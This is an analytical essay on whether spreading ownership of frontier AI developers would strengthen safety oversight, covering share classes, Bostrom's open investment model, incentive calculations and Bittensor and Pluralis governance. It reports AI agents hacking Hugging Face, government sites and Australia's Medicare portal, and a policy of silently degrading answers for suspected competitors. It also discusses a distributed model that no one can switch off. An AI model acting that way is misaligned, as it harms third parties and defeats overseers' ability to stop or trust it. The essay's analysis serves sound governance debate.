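# Would decentralized or tokenized ownership of frontier AI help or hinder safety oversight?

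## What does it mean to spread ownership of an AI developer, and what does safety oversight need?

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and at several of them a very small group of people controls the board. Some writers, politicians and the teams behind some software projects want many more people to own such companies. Some would issue tokens that trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Others favour cooperatives, shares held by ordinary investors worldwide, or a public fund that holds stakes for all citizens. The usual motives are a fairer division of the wealth and a distrust of concentrated power, which leaves open whether wider ownership would also make AI safer.

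Safety oversight means the checks, inside and outside a developer, that can detect a dangerous model or practice and have it changed or stopped. Wider ownership could strengthen those checks, weaken them or leave them unchanged, depending largely on which part of ownership changes hands.

### Profits and votes

Someone who owns part of a company usually has both economic rights and control rights. Economic rights are a claim on profits, dividends or sale value. Control rights are the power to elect directors, vote on decisions or block them. An ordinary share carries both, which is why people speak of "ownership" as if it were one thing. A company can separate them in its charter by creating share classes, which carry different votes or different claims on profit.

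Suppose an AI company issues a million P shares, which split the profit equally but carry no votes, and one V share, which carries every vote but no profit. A million people receive one P share each, and the founder keeps the V share. In a year when the company pays out $10 billion, each P holder collects $10,000, but the founder still elects every director. If those directors approve a model that all the P holders think is reckless, the P holders cannot vote against it.

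The reverse is just as easy to set up. One investor could hold the entire claim on profit while a million people hold one vote each, and a safety proposal would then need 500,001 votes to be sure of passing. So either profit rights or voting rights can be spread among any number of people while one holder keeps all of the other.

Real companies fall between these extremes, and small differences in voting share matter a lot. A holder with 50.1% of the votes wins every question that a simple majority settles, so the remaining 49.9% confers almost no control, whether ten people hold it or ten million. Anthropic's plan for its stock market listing includes a single share with 50.1% of the votes and no economic rights, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Lichtenberg also cites figures from the finance professor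 Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

Knowing that the public "owns" part of an AI company therefore gives us very little information about who decides what the company does. Anyone who argues that sharing profits would lead to safer decisions needs to explain how the people who receive the money could affect the developer's conduct. Holders without votes have a little leverage, since they can sell their holdings, which worries managers if the price falls, and can sometimes sue, but this is much weaker than the power to replace the board.

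### Four forms of wider ownership

The newest way to spread ownership is the governance token, a tradable digital asset whose holders can vote on how to run a project, usually with one vote per token. Some projects have no conventional board and run as a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders vote on proposals that software on a blockchain then carries out. Governance tokens mainly spread control rights, and they may or may not carry a claim on profits. Because the tokens trade freely, people can also buy and sell the votes.

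A cooperative works on nearly the opposite principle. Its workers, customers or suppliers own it, and each member usually has one vote, however much money they have put in. But a cooperative cannot raise money by selling control to outsiders, which is a serious handicap in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure.

Widely held shares are the familiar case. Many investors own the company's stock, some through pension or index funds, and no single holder dominates. Shareholders normally get votes in proportion to their shares. But as the P and V example shows, selling stock to the public spreads the economic rights, and it spreads control only as far as the share classes allow.

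The last form is public ownership through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares or other assets for the public. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a government stake in AI companies is an example. Such a fund spreads the economic rights about as widely as possible, since every citizen may benefit through public spending or a dividend. The control rights go to the government, whose officials cast whatever votes the shares carry, and citizens influence those votes only through elections.

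These differences matter more than the shared label "decentralized". With tokens and ordinary shares, people with more money can buy more influence. In a cooperative, the members hold influence, and in a public fund, political officeholders do.

### What safety oversight consists of

For oversight to work, someone has to notice a problem, the news has to reach a person with authority, that person has to decide to act, and the decision has to take effect. A failure at any step can undo good work at the others.

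Inside a developer, the board of directors has final authority. It can dismiss the chief executive and may delegate safety questions to a committee of its members. Safety staff test models, and some employees may have the power to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Whistleblowers matter when normal reporting fails, because they take warnings that managers ignored to more senior people or outside the company.

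Evaluators, regulators and courts provide oversight from outside the company. Evaluators test models or look for incidents independently of the developer. Regulators can demand information and impose penalties where a law gives them the power, though few laws yet target frontier developers specifically. Courts can award damages or order a practice to stop. They mostly act after the harm, but the prospect of a lawsuit can make managers careful beforehand.

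A series of incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested most of these checks. They involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) relays a New York Times report that employees had warned management months earlier about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Employees had noticed and reported the problem, so the failure was in how those in charge decided to respond.

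In a second case, OpenAI did not notice that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American capital markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered the access. In June, another agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Regulators therefore could not respond to the intrusion for weeks after OpenAI knew about it.

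The courts became involved last. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action over the Hugging Face breach in San Francisco, under California's computer fraud law.

Outsiders can find problems that a developer misses. But Transluce had no power to switch off OpenAI's agents, and in most situations only people inside the company that runs a model can stop it quickly.

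### Where the owners come in

Owners of a large company seldom give operational orders. In a standard US corporation, shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers. The directors appoint the chief executive, who sets budgets and release dates and decides how much authority the safety staff have. An engineer who can halt a training run therefore has that power only as long as managers allow it, and the managers answer to a board that the owners chose. Owners can thus influence every internal check, though indirectly and usually slowly.

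On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. It is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signers promised to put internal controls in place and to engage an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), they also promised to set up a committee within each company's board to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

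According to Görgen, who draws partly on coverage in Politico, no public authority receives those reports or has a right to see them, and none can impose sanctions. He also writes that the accord hands the audits to the boards, which slightly overstates their role, since an outside firm does the auditing and the board committee judges the results. His main claim fits the other accounts. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord a "statement of principles" when he and Trump presented it (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and Trump described it as "morally binding". The text leaves room for later legislation.

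The government has since become more involved. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to do its work, and commissioned a report on risks including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

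That last item is the only one of the five that the companies merely aim for, and the other four depend on it. None of the five requires a company to show the auditor's findings to the government, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline.

So for now, safety audits go to the board. Whoever holds the control rights elects the directors, the directors staff the committee, and the committee decides whether the auditor's findings change anything. Calling the directors "independent" does not necessarily change this. Under American stock exchange rules, an independent director is roughly one who has no job at the company and no significant business with it. A controlling shareholder may still have picked that director and may decline to re-elect him. The signers of the accord may mean something stricter, but the ordinary meaning would permit a committee whose members owe their seats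 to the person whose decisions they review.

The best reason to think that ownership matters for safety is that whoever holds the control rights chooses who reads the audits. Transferring only economic rights would leave the same people reading them.

Relying heavily on owners of any kind faces a serious objection. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued in response to the accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the developers' decisions. If he is right, replacing one group of owners with another achieves little as long as the owners collect the profit and outsiders suffer the harm. It is unclear whether this would still be true if the owners were so numerous that they included many of the people at risk.

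### Three tests and a baseline

Three tests make it possible to compare such different arrangements.

The first requirement is accountability, which means that someone answers for a decision. To check for it, an observer can look for both a named person or body that approved a model's release and someone else who can dismiss or sue them. A company with a dominant founder can easily name who approved a release, but dismissing that person may be close to impossible.

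Speed means how quickly a developer can stop something dangerous, measured in hours from a credible warning to the actual halt. That figure must include any notice period, voting window or other wait that the developer's own rules impose. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns without needing a vote of its owners.

The third test is resistance to capture, which is control of a body by a party whose interests differ from those the body is meant to serve. A useful sign is the smallest number of holders who can together carry a vote, which is one if a founder has 50.1% of the votes. A low number does not prove capture, since that founder may be conscientious, but it means a hostile party would have to persuade, buy or threaten only a few people. Turnout matters as much as the distribution of votes, because if holders cast only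 20% of all votes, a bloc with slightly more than 10% wins.

An arrangement can do well on one test for the same reason it does badly on another. A small emergency council that may act without a general vote can respond quickly, but anyone trying to control it needs to influence only a few people.

The standard of comparison is the companies that exist today, none of which is an ideal overseer. Some are led by founders, as Meta is by Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic is partly trust-led: its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The record of existing companies is mixed at best. OpenAI, which two of its founders run, missed intrusions by its own agents and was slow to report one of them to a foreign government, but it also halted a rollout when it had doubts. A new form of ownership could improve on that record without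 being flawless. However, a founder with concentrated control who becomes alarmed can stop a model with a phone call, and a new form of ownership would have to compete with that real strength.

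## Why might wider ownership make frontier AI safer?

Supporters of wider ownership want to make it possible to remove a founder who ignores the danger of a model or wants the power it offers. If he holds most of the votes, nobody inside the company can dismiss him. Supporters also expect rival countries to race less if those countries own part of the leading company, and some believe that owners who would suffer from an accident will take more care to prevent one.

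### A company that anyone can buy into

The most developed proposal is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean, roughly, AI that could transform the economy and national security if fully deployed. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and people worldwide can buy shares in them.

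His fullest example is a single American company listed on the stock market. Individuals, investment funds and foreign governments, including rival ones, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities meant to benefit all of humanity would hold a significant portion. The company's charter would call for a board that meets more often than usual and has its own resources for internal oversight.

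Bostrom illustrates the voting rules with three share classes that all receive profits, but a class A share has 1 vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive class C. Bostrom would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely, but such large differences in votes per share make it easy to concentrate control. If the company issued a billion A shares, a million C shares and no B shares, the C shares would carry half of all the votes but receive only 0.1% of the profit. A founder who held all the C shares would need only one A share to have a majority.

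Bostrom calls the rules that governments impose "the other half" of the picture, alongside ownership. The host government could block an unsafe product, or halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. He leaves the details of these rules aside because governments would need them under any form of ownership. Most of the direct safety oversight in his scheme thus comes from regulation, which could apply equally well to a company that one founder controls. For Bostrom, wide ownership contributes to safety mainly by changing the incentives of powerful people.

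He describes the model as an ideal that the present situation already resembles. Anthropic's planned listing would bring the situation closer to that ideal, but mostly economically, because a single share would still carry a majority of the votes.

### Rivals and elites with a stake

A country with no share in the leading AI company gets nothing if that company succeeds, so it has good reason to build its own AGI first or to sabotage the leader. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to such a country and losing is worth 0. If its citizens own 20% of the rival company, losing is worth 20, and the difference between winning and losing falls from 100 to 80. Officials who personally own stock would also lose money if their government attacked the company's data centres.

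A less intense race would help safety because a developer with a comfortable lead has time to pause and test its safeguards. But owning shares does not protect a country from military inferiority. Bostrom accepts that the US might refuse to sell its most capable AI abroad, and that rivals might therefore continue their own projects even if they owned shares and trusted the US to respect them. He expects shareholding to reduce the urgency or scale of those projects "at the margins". The 20% limit, which prevents one country from dominating the company, also limits how much shareholding can reduce a country's incentive to run a rival project.

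The number of companies also matters. A company that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, but when several are close together, one that holds back a dangerous product may lose the business to another. Bostrom does not favor either version of his model. A single company would make pausing easier, but it would also hold more power than any AI developer has today.

Investors who own shares in all the developers could ease this dilemma, since they do not care which one wins. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) discusses research on such diversified shareholders. If managers respond to these shareholders' interest in the combined value of their companies, some coordination failures between the companies disappear, but the managers may also exploit a joint monopoly without making an agreement that competition authorities could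 punish. Common owners of AI developers might want a slower race and higher prices for the same reason.

A government might be tempted to seize an AI company that earned enormous profits or became central to national security. Bostrom argues that if politicians and wealthy people in many countries owned its stock, they would have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. He trusts these long-established rights more than a new institution for AGI, and he thinks a treaty organisation modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat would be slower to set up. He would add protections such as placing data centres abroad, or even giving several countries keys to shut them down jointly.

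Wider ownership could also weaken safety oversight, because a legislator with a large holding loses money when a regulator delays a model by six months, whether or not the delay is wise. Bostrom wants governments to give up confiscation but keep the power to regulate. Shareholders may see little difference between the two if a government orders their most profitable model off the market for a year, and under his proposal those shareholders would include some of the most influential people in the world.

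### Would it be more equal than nationalisation?

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread AGI's benefits and influence more equally than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. World wealth has a Gini of about 0.89. He estimates that world stock ownership is slightly more unequal, perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, because rich people own a larger share of financial assets than of total wealth.

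For the nationalised project, he assumes that Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, have equal stakes and that everyone else has nothing. If a fraction q of the population shares everything equally, the Gini coefficient is 1 − q, which here is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

This advantage for open investment could easily disappear, because most people who own stock own very little of it. If a share q of the population owns stock and the Gini among owners is g, the Gini for the whole population is 1 − q(1 − g). If one person in five worldwide owned some stock, directly or through a pension, and g was 0.8, the world Gini would be 0.96, the same as for nationalisation. Two people in five would have to own stock to bring it down to 0.92.

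Votes can also be more concentrated than money. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the voting rights in S&P 500 companies. He compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also delegate their power, although savers do not elect the people who run BlackRock.

He has better support for doubting that Americans would really control a nationalised project. Only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

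### The danger of concentrated power

Advanced AI could make secret control more dangerous than it was in the 1940s. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers, police officers and officials to obey them, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military force. A small group that controlled such systems would need far fewer people to obey it.

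He expects open global investment to lower this risk through a "dual veto", because both the company and the government would hold significant power. This protection depends on the two being independent. If a single founder controls the company and is a close ally of the president, the two of them can agree on almost anything. Wider ownership would help only if it included votes and not just profits, because the founder would then also have to worry about a board he did not choose.

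Other writers see concentration as the main danger but do not propose wider share ownership. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety comes from error correction. He says medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, whereas a few private companies now decide who may do frontier AI research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it.

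Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons that would give scientists outside the companies access to the most capable models and enough computing power to study them. His example supports this proposal better than it supports wider ownership. Anthropic's owners, no matter how many there were, stood to gain from a policy that held back competitors, and the objections came from outside researchers.

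Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026, calling a balance of power the foundation of safety. If only one person had a superintelligent system for hacking, he writes, that person could break into almost any computer, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems. This is plausible where defenders can keep up with attackers. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill many people before anyone had developed a defence.

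Zuckerberg's remedy is to give everyone access to AI tools, which would leave him in charge of Meta. He also opposes delays, warning that slowing American model releases by even a month could put American leadership at significant risk (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

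Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, agrees with Zuckerberg about decentralisation but does not trust him to deliver it. In *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he recalls that Meta promised to connect its social network Threads to ActivityPub, an open standard that lets separate networks exchange posts. Meta largely stopped work on the connection once Threads was successful. This suggests an advantage of ownership over access, because if Meta's priorities change, it can withdraw a free tool more easily than it can take back voting shares it has sold.

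### Owners who share the harm

Alex Pascal objected to relying on owners because they collect the profit while outsiders suffer the harm. That objection should weaken as the number of owners grows, because more of the people at risk are then owners too.

Suppose that releasing a model produces a gain G, which M shareholders split equally, and a harm H, which falls equally on all N people in the world. Each shareholder gains G/M and loses H/N. A purely self-interested shareholder approves the release if G/M is greater than H/N, or in other words if

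H < G × N/M.

The world as a whole is worse off whenever the harm H exceeds the gain G, so N/M measures how far the owners' interests differ from everyone's. A founder with a fraction s of the profit approves if H < G × N × s. The table uses a world population N of 8.2 billion and a gain G of $10 billion.

| Who decides | Largest harm accepted, as a multiple of the gain | Largest harm accepted for a $10 billion gain |
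|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world, with equal shares | 1 | $10 billion |
| 340 million equal shareholders | about 24 | about $240 billion |
| 82 million equal shareholders | 100 | $1 trillion |
| A founder with 2% of the profit | 164 million | $1.64 quintillion |

Spreading ownership greatly reduces the harm that owners would tolerate. The founder's limit is thousands of times the world's annual economic output, so on this reckoning he would never have a financial reason to hold back. With 82 million equal shareholders, the limit is 1.64 million times lower, but they would still approve a release that cost the world $1 trillion and earned them $10 billion. Even if all of the roughly 340 million Americans owned equal shares, they would accept harms about 24 times as large as their gain.

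The founder's result depends on his share of the profit, not on how many votes he has. Someone who controls the company but receives none of its profit has no financial reason to accept any harm. By this formula, the financially disinterested trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have even less reason to accept harm than 82 million shareholders would. The calculation therefore supports separating control from profit at least as strongly as it supports adding owners.

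Diversified owners have another reason for caution. The theory of universal ownership holds that an investor who owns a slice of the whole economy loses money when one company damages others. Suppose a release earns the developer $10 billion but costs other companies $12 billion. Someone who owns one-millionth of every company gains $10,000 and loses $12,000, so self-interest leads them to vote against the release. An investor with a much larger slice would have the same reason to vote no. This incentive works well for harms that reduce company profits, such as a wave of cyberattacks on businesses, but much less well for deaths and other harms that hardly affect share prices.

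The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita applied the theory to climate change in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) and found it weak. Index funds, which buy a slice of a whole market, bear only a fraction of the social cost of warming. One manager may also run dozens of funds whose interests conflict. And most companies are private or have a controlling shareholder, whom the funds cannot outvote. The last problem also applies to founder-controlled AI developers.

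### What the formula leaves out

People are rarely as selfish as the formula implies. Hart and Zingales consider a company that can earn $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A shareholder gives the damage a weight λ, from 0 if he doesn't care about other people at all to 1 if he cares about the damage as much as profit. He votes for the clean option if 100 is greater than 150 − 60λ, which requires λ to be above 5/6. This threshold is high because they assume that each shareholder feels responsible only for a share of the damage proportional to his holding.

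*Exit versus Voice*, a later paper by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), lets shareholders weigh the whole effect on society. It finds that if most investors are diversified and even slightly concerned about others, a binding shareholder vote produces the choice a benevolent planner would make. In the pollution example, the clean option leaves society $10 better off and costs an owner of one-millionth of the company $0.00005. That owner will vote for it if λ, the weight they put on society's gain, is above five millionths. If most investors do not care about others at all, voting does nothing to reduce pollution.

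Suppose an AI release earns $10 billion and causes $500 billion of harm. One of 82 million equal shareholders would gain about $122 and lose about $61. He would vote no if he gave the world's net loss of $490 billion a weight of only about 1 in 8 billion. A founder with a 2% stake would gain $200 million, and he would vote no if he gave that loss a weight of about 1 in 2,450. If people weigh harm this way, a slightly altruistic founder is nearly as safe as a dispersed group of owners, provided he believes the harm is real.

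Broccardo and colleagues assume that everybody knows how large the harm is, but experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. An owner who thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is will accept ten times too much risk. Trading may make this worse because worried investors sell their shares to optimists, so an AI company could have many shareholders who are still much less worried than the public. But a founder is often an optimist too, and nobody can outvote him when he is wrong.

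People not yet born cannot own shares. If nine-tenths of the harm falls on them, living shareholders bear only a tenth of it, so they tolerate ten times as much total harm as if they bore all of it. This matters most for human extinction, which would prevent all future generations from existing.

Extinction would also kill the founder, and a billionaire will usually pay far more than other people to avoid the same risk of death. The formula leaves this out because it puts the same dollar value on everyone's loss. Suppose ordinary shareholders would accept a one-in-a-million risk of dying for $10, and the founder would want $100,000. An ordinary shareholder would then accept a risk of about 1 in 82,000 for a gain of $122, and the founder would accept a risk of 1 in 500 for his $200 million. The founder still accepts 164 times as much risk, down from 1.64 million times under the formula. The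 gap could disappear for a founder who already has more money than he can use and cares mainly about staying alive.

### Profit, wealth and speed

Bostrom argues that AGI could affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they would care about more than their dividends. He is answering a common objection to wider share ownership, that AI is too dangerous to leave to companies that serve shareholders' financial interests (a principle known as shareholder primacy). American law already gives directors considerable freedom to look beyond immediate profit, and it gives directors of public benefit corporations more. Hart and Zingales add that directors owe a duty to shareholders' welfare as a whole, including their ethical concerns.

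But they also describe how dispersed ownership can make a responsible company less responsible. Suppose that their clean company is worth $100 and that a bidder who cares only about money offers shareholders $120, planning to pollute and earn $150. He says he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110 if he wins a majority. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision will hardly affect the result, so he sells, even if most shareholders would have voted against the takeover. No one has a financial reason to buy the polluting company for $150 and clean it up, since that would lose $50.

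Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift". American courts have since made such two-price offers very difficult, and companies have adopted defences that effectively force a bidder to hold a vote. Hart and Zingales think the drift may continue anyway, because many directors and fund managers believe they must maximise the share price. One protection they suggest is for a founder to keep voting control, as at Google and Facebook. A safety-minded founder who gives up his voting majority therefore risks weakening the company's commitment to safety.

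*When Fiduciaries Collide*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a trustee of a diversified trust who asks a company to reduce harms that damage the trust's other investments. The directors refuse because the change would lower the value of the company's own shares. Both sides are carrying out their legal duties. The trustee can campaign to remove the directors, but that works only if voting power is spread widely enough.

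Unequal wealth creates a further difficulty, because the table assumed equal shareholdings. According to Bostrom, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of public equities. If the richest 1% of the 82 million shareholders held 54% of the shares in equal amounts, they would have a majority and would accept harms up to 5,400 times the gain, instead of 100 times. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He replies that they would probably have even less under a US government project or a private company, and that governments and charities could buy shares for them. The second reply depends on governments and charities spending the money.

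Critics also object that the model would enrich founders and early investors, whom they blame for making the world more dangerous. Taxes could recover part of this windfall, although Bostrom wants governments to promise not to impose special punitive taxes.

Bostrom himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that neither new regulations nor ordinary corporate procedures will keep up if AI capabilities advance very quickly. He compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgement. The faster things move, he writes, the more the outcome depends on "the values and competence of the specific individuals who occupy key positions". He proposes close ties between the company and the government, such as officials who work inside the company or regular meetings with an expert task force.

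In such a period, 82 million shareholders could not decide whether to stop a particular training run, even if small owners had more reason to vote than they do. They would have to influence the decision earlier, by choosing the board.

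## How do token-owned AI projects work, and who runs them?

In some AI projects, people buy tokens or earn them by supplying computing power, and software hands out the rewards. There is no board for the owners to choose. Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services in its own currency, already works this way. Pluralis Research plans something more radical, a model that many contributors would own together and none could copy.

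Some tokens that carry an AI company's name give their holders no say in how it is run. In June 2025 the brokerage Robinhood announced that it would give European customers tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX, then both private companies. OpenAI replied that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it did not endorse them. Such tokens follow the estimated value of the company's shares but, like the P shares in the earlier example, carry no vote.

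### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor's currency, TAO, had a market value of $3.4 billion in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). The network then had 128 active subnets, each a marketplace for one kind of work, such as generating text, predicting how proteins fold or running models for customers.

Whoever creates a subnet writes its rules, which define the work and how to judge it. Bittensor's *Understanding Subnets* notes that the creator keeps these rules in a code repository outside the blockchain. Participants called miners do the work on their own computers. Validators test the results and score each miner, and the blockchain uses the scores to calculate pay.

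The money comes from new tokens. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the network issues about 3,600 TAO a day. That amount was worth roughly $1.2 million at the March price. Each subnet also has its own token, and the network sends more of the new TAO to subnets whose tokens have a higher average price. That TAO supports trading in the subnet's token, and the network pays participants in that token. By default, 18% of this pay goes to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and their backers.

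Token holders' buying and selling therefore determines which subnets grow. Someone who thinks a subnet is dangerous can sell its token, and someone who expects it to be profitable can buy it.

In Bittensor, a validator's influence on scoring is proportional to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have committed to the network.

| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
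| Score from validator A | 40 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score from validator B | 35 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score from validator C | 25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Highest score that half the stake supports | | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of the miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Validator A gives miner 1 a score of 0.6, but A has only 40 of the 100 staked tokens. A and B together have 75, and both give miner 1 at least 0.2, so the network cuts A's score to 0.2. It then averages the trimmed scores, weighted by stake, to set each miner's pay. The trimming stops a large validator from overpaying a friend. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) points out that this protection ends at half the stake. With 51 of the 100 tokens, A could keep its 0.6.

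### A model that nobody can copy

In most training over the internet, each participant has a full copy of the model. Any participant can then keep that copy and remove its safeguards. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes splitting the model among participants instead. Long works for Pluralis, so his account of the benefits is a developer's case for his own product.

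In protocol learning, people contribute computing power to a training run and receive a proportional share of the model. The share is a transferable credential, in effect a token, and people need one to use the model. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay divided among the participants' computers, with several copies of each piece. The computers holding the pieces have to work together to answer a question.

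Long wants extracting a usable copy of the model to cost more than retraining it from scratch, for commercial as well as protective reasons. A copy would run more cheaply in an ordinary data centre, so customers would have little reason to pay the contributors, and people would stop contributing. He left the technical details of the credentials to later work.

The network also has to catch contributors who claim a reward without doing the computation. Long knows of no efficient way to prove that each piece of work is correct, but contributors could put down a deposit that they lose if a spot check finds an error. Suppose a piece of work costs $10 to compute and pays $12, and the network checks one piece in 20. An honest contributor makes $2 per piece. With a $1,000 deposit, a contributor who skips the computation makes $12 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses $1,000 in the other, an average loss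 of $38.60 per piece.

The same design makes a dangerous model very hard to stop. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal. A company can cut the power to its servers, but a protocol model keeps running as long as the remaining computers hold at least one copy of every piece.

Suppose a model is split into 100 pieces, with ten copies of each piece, and each of 1,000 contributors holds one copy. If a random half of them quit in alarm, each piece has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing, and the whole model has a roughly 90% chance of surviving. If 70% quit, it still has about a 6% chance. The people who stay could also make new copies of a piece before its last copy is lost. They would have a financial reason to do so, because a powerful model earns them money, and newcomers could join for the same reason. If a court wanted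 the model shut down, there would be no single owner it could order to do it.

Long suggests sabotage as an emergency way to stop a training run. Outsiders could join the run and deliberately contribute bad work, accepting the loss of their deposits. A million bad contributions at $38.60 each would cost $38.6 million, which a government could easily afford. But a criminal or a rival could sabotage a harmless model the same way, so the network's designers have every reason to improve the checks until sabotage fails. Long acknowledges that near-perfect checking would rule out sabotage, and that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

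He nevertheless argues that protocol learning would reduce the overall risk. Contributors would share the largest models, so developers would have less reason to race each other. That holds only if the shared model is the largest and a single protocol wins, because several protocols competing for the same contributors would also create a race. His point about copying is stronger. If nobody can extract the weights, nobody can secretly retrain the model to help with an attack, which is an advantage over publishing the weights. However, no single participant can withdraw the model either.

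### Who can change Bittensor's rules?

Bittensor once split control over software changes between two bodies, which its *Governance* described in December 2024. Three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, formed a "Triumvirate" that proposed changes, and a Senate had to approve each proposal by a majority. The Senate had twelve seats, and each senator needed more than 2% of the network's total stake, including tokens that other holders delegated to them.

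Bittensor's Senate no longer exists. According to the mid-2026 version of *Governance*, there is "no on-chain voting today", and upgrades go through an account controlled by three Opentensor Foundation keys. TAO holders therefore have no formal vote on the software that determines TAO's value. Under the capture test, an attacker would need to persuade or threaten at most three key holders.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a planned replacement that would let a group of up to 20 people submit proposals. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal within seven days. It would then go to as many as 32 reviewers, half of them owners of the most valuable subnets and half among the largest holders of stake. Yuma, a subsidiary of the crypto investor Digital Currency Group, claims to have more than $200 million staked on the network (Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked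 on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*), so it might well qualify as a reviewer.

The reviewers would have one or two days to object, and not voting would count as consent. With all 32 seats filled, cancelling a proposal would take 17 votes, so it would pass if 16 reviewers voted against it and the other 16 did not vote. If 24 voted in favour of an urgent change, it would take effect at the next block, about 12 seconds later. Until Bittensor fills the reviewers' seats, the Triumvirate would face no additional check.

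In May 2026, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves promised that the new system would arrive that summer and that the Foundation would eventually dissolve, according to *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* in TAO Daily, a news site devoted to Bittensor. By November, Bittensor's *Releases* listed upgrades up to the forthcoming version 487, but none of the entries introduced the new system.

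When Steeves stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive, he acknowledged that the network was not fully decentralised. According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*, he argued that Bittensor cannot claim to be unstoppable while a small group controls the chain. Steeves's goal is an unstoppable network, which would be a serious problem for safety oversight. The three keys are currently the main reason that Bittensor falls short of that goal.

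Control of a single subnet is easier to buy. In July 2026, Bittensor began letting outsiders take over subnets more than a year old by locking up enough of the subnet's tokens. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) presents this change as a reward for long-term commitment. After an accounting change accidentally made takeovers cheaper, Bittensor raised the threshold in August to 18% of the eligible tokens, held behind one account.

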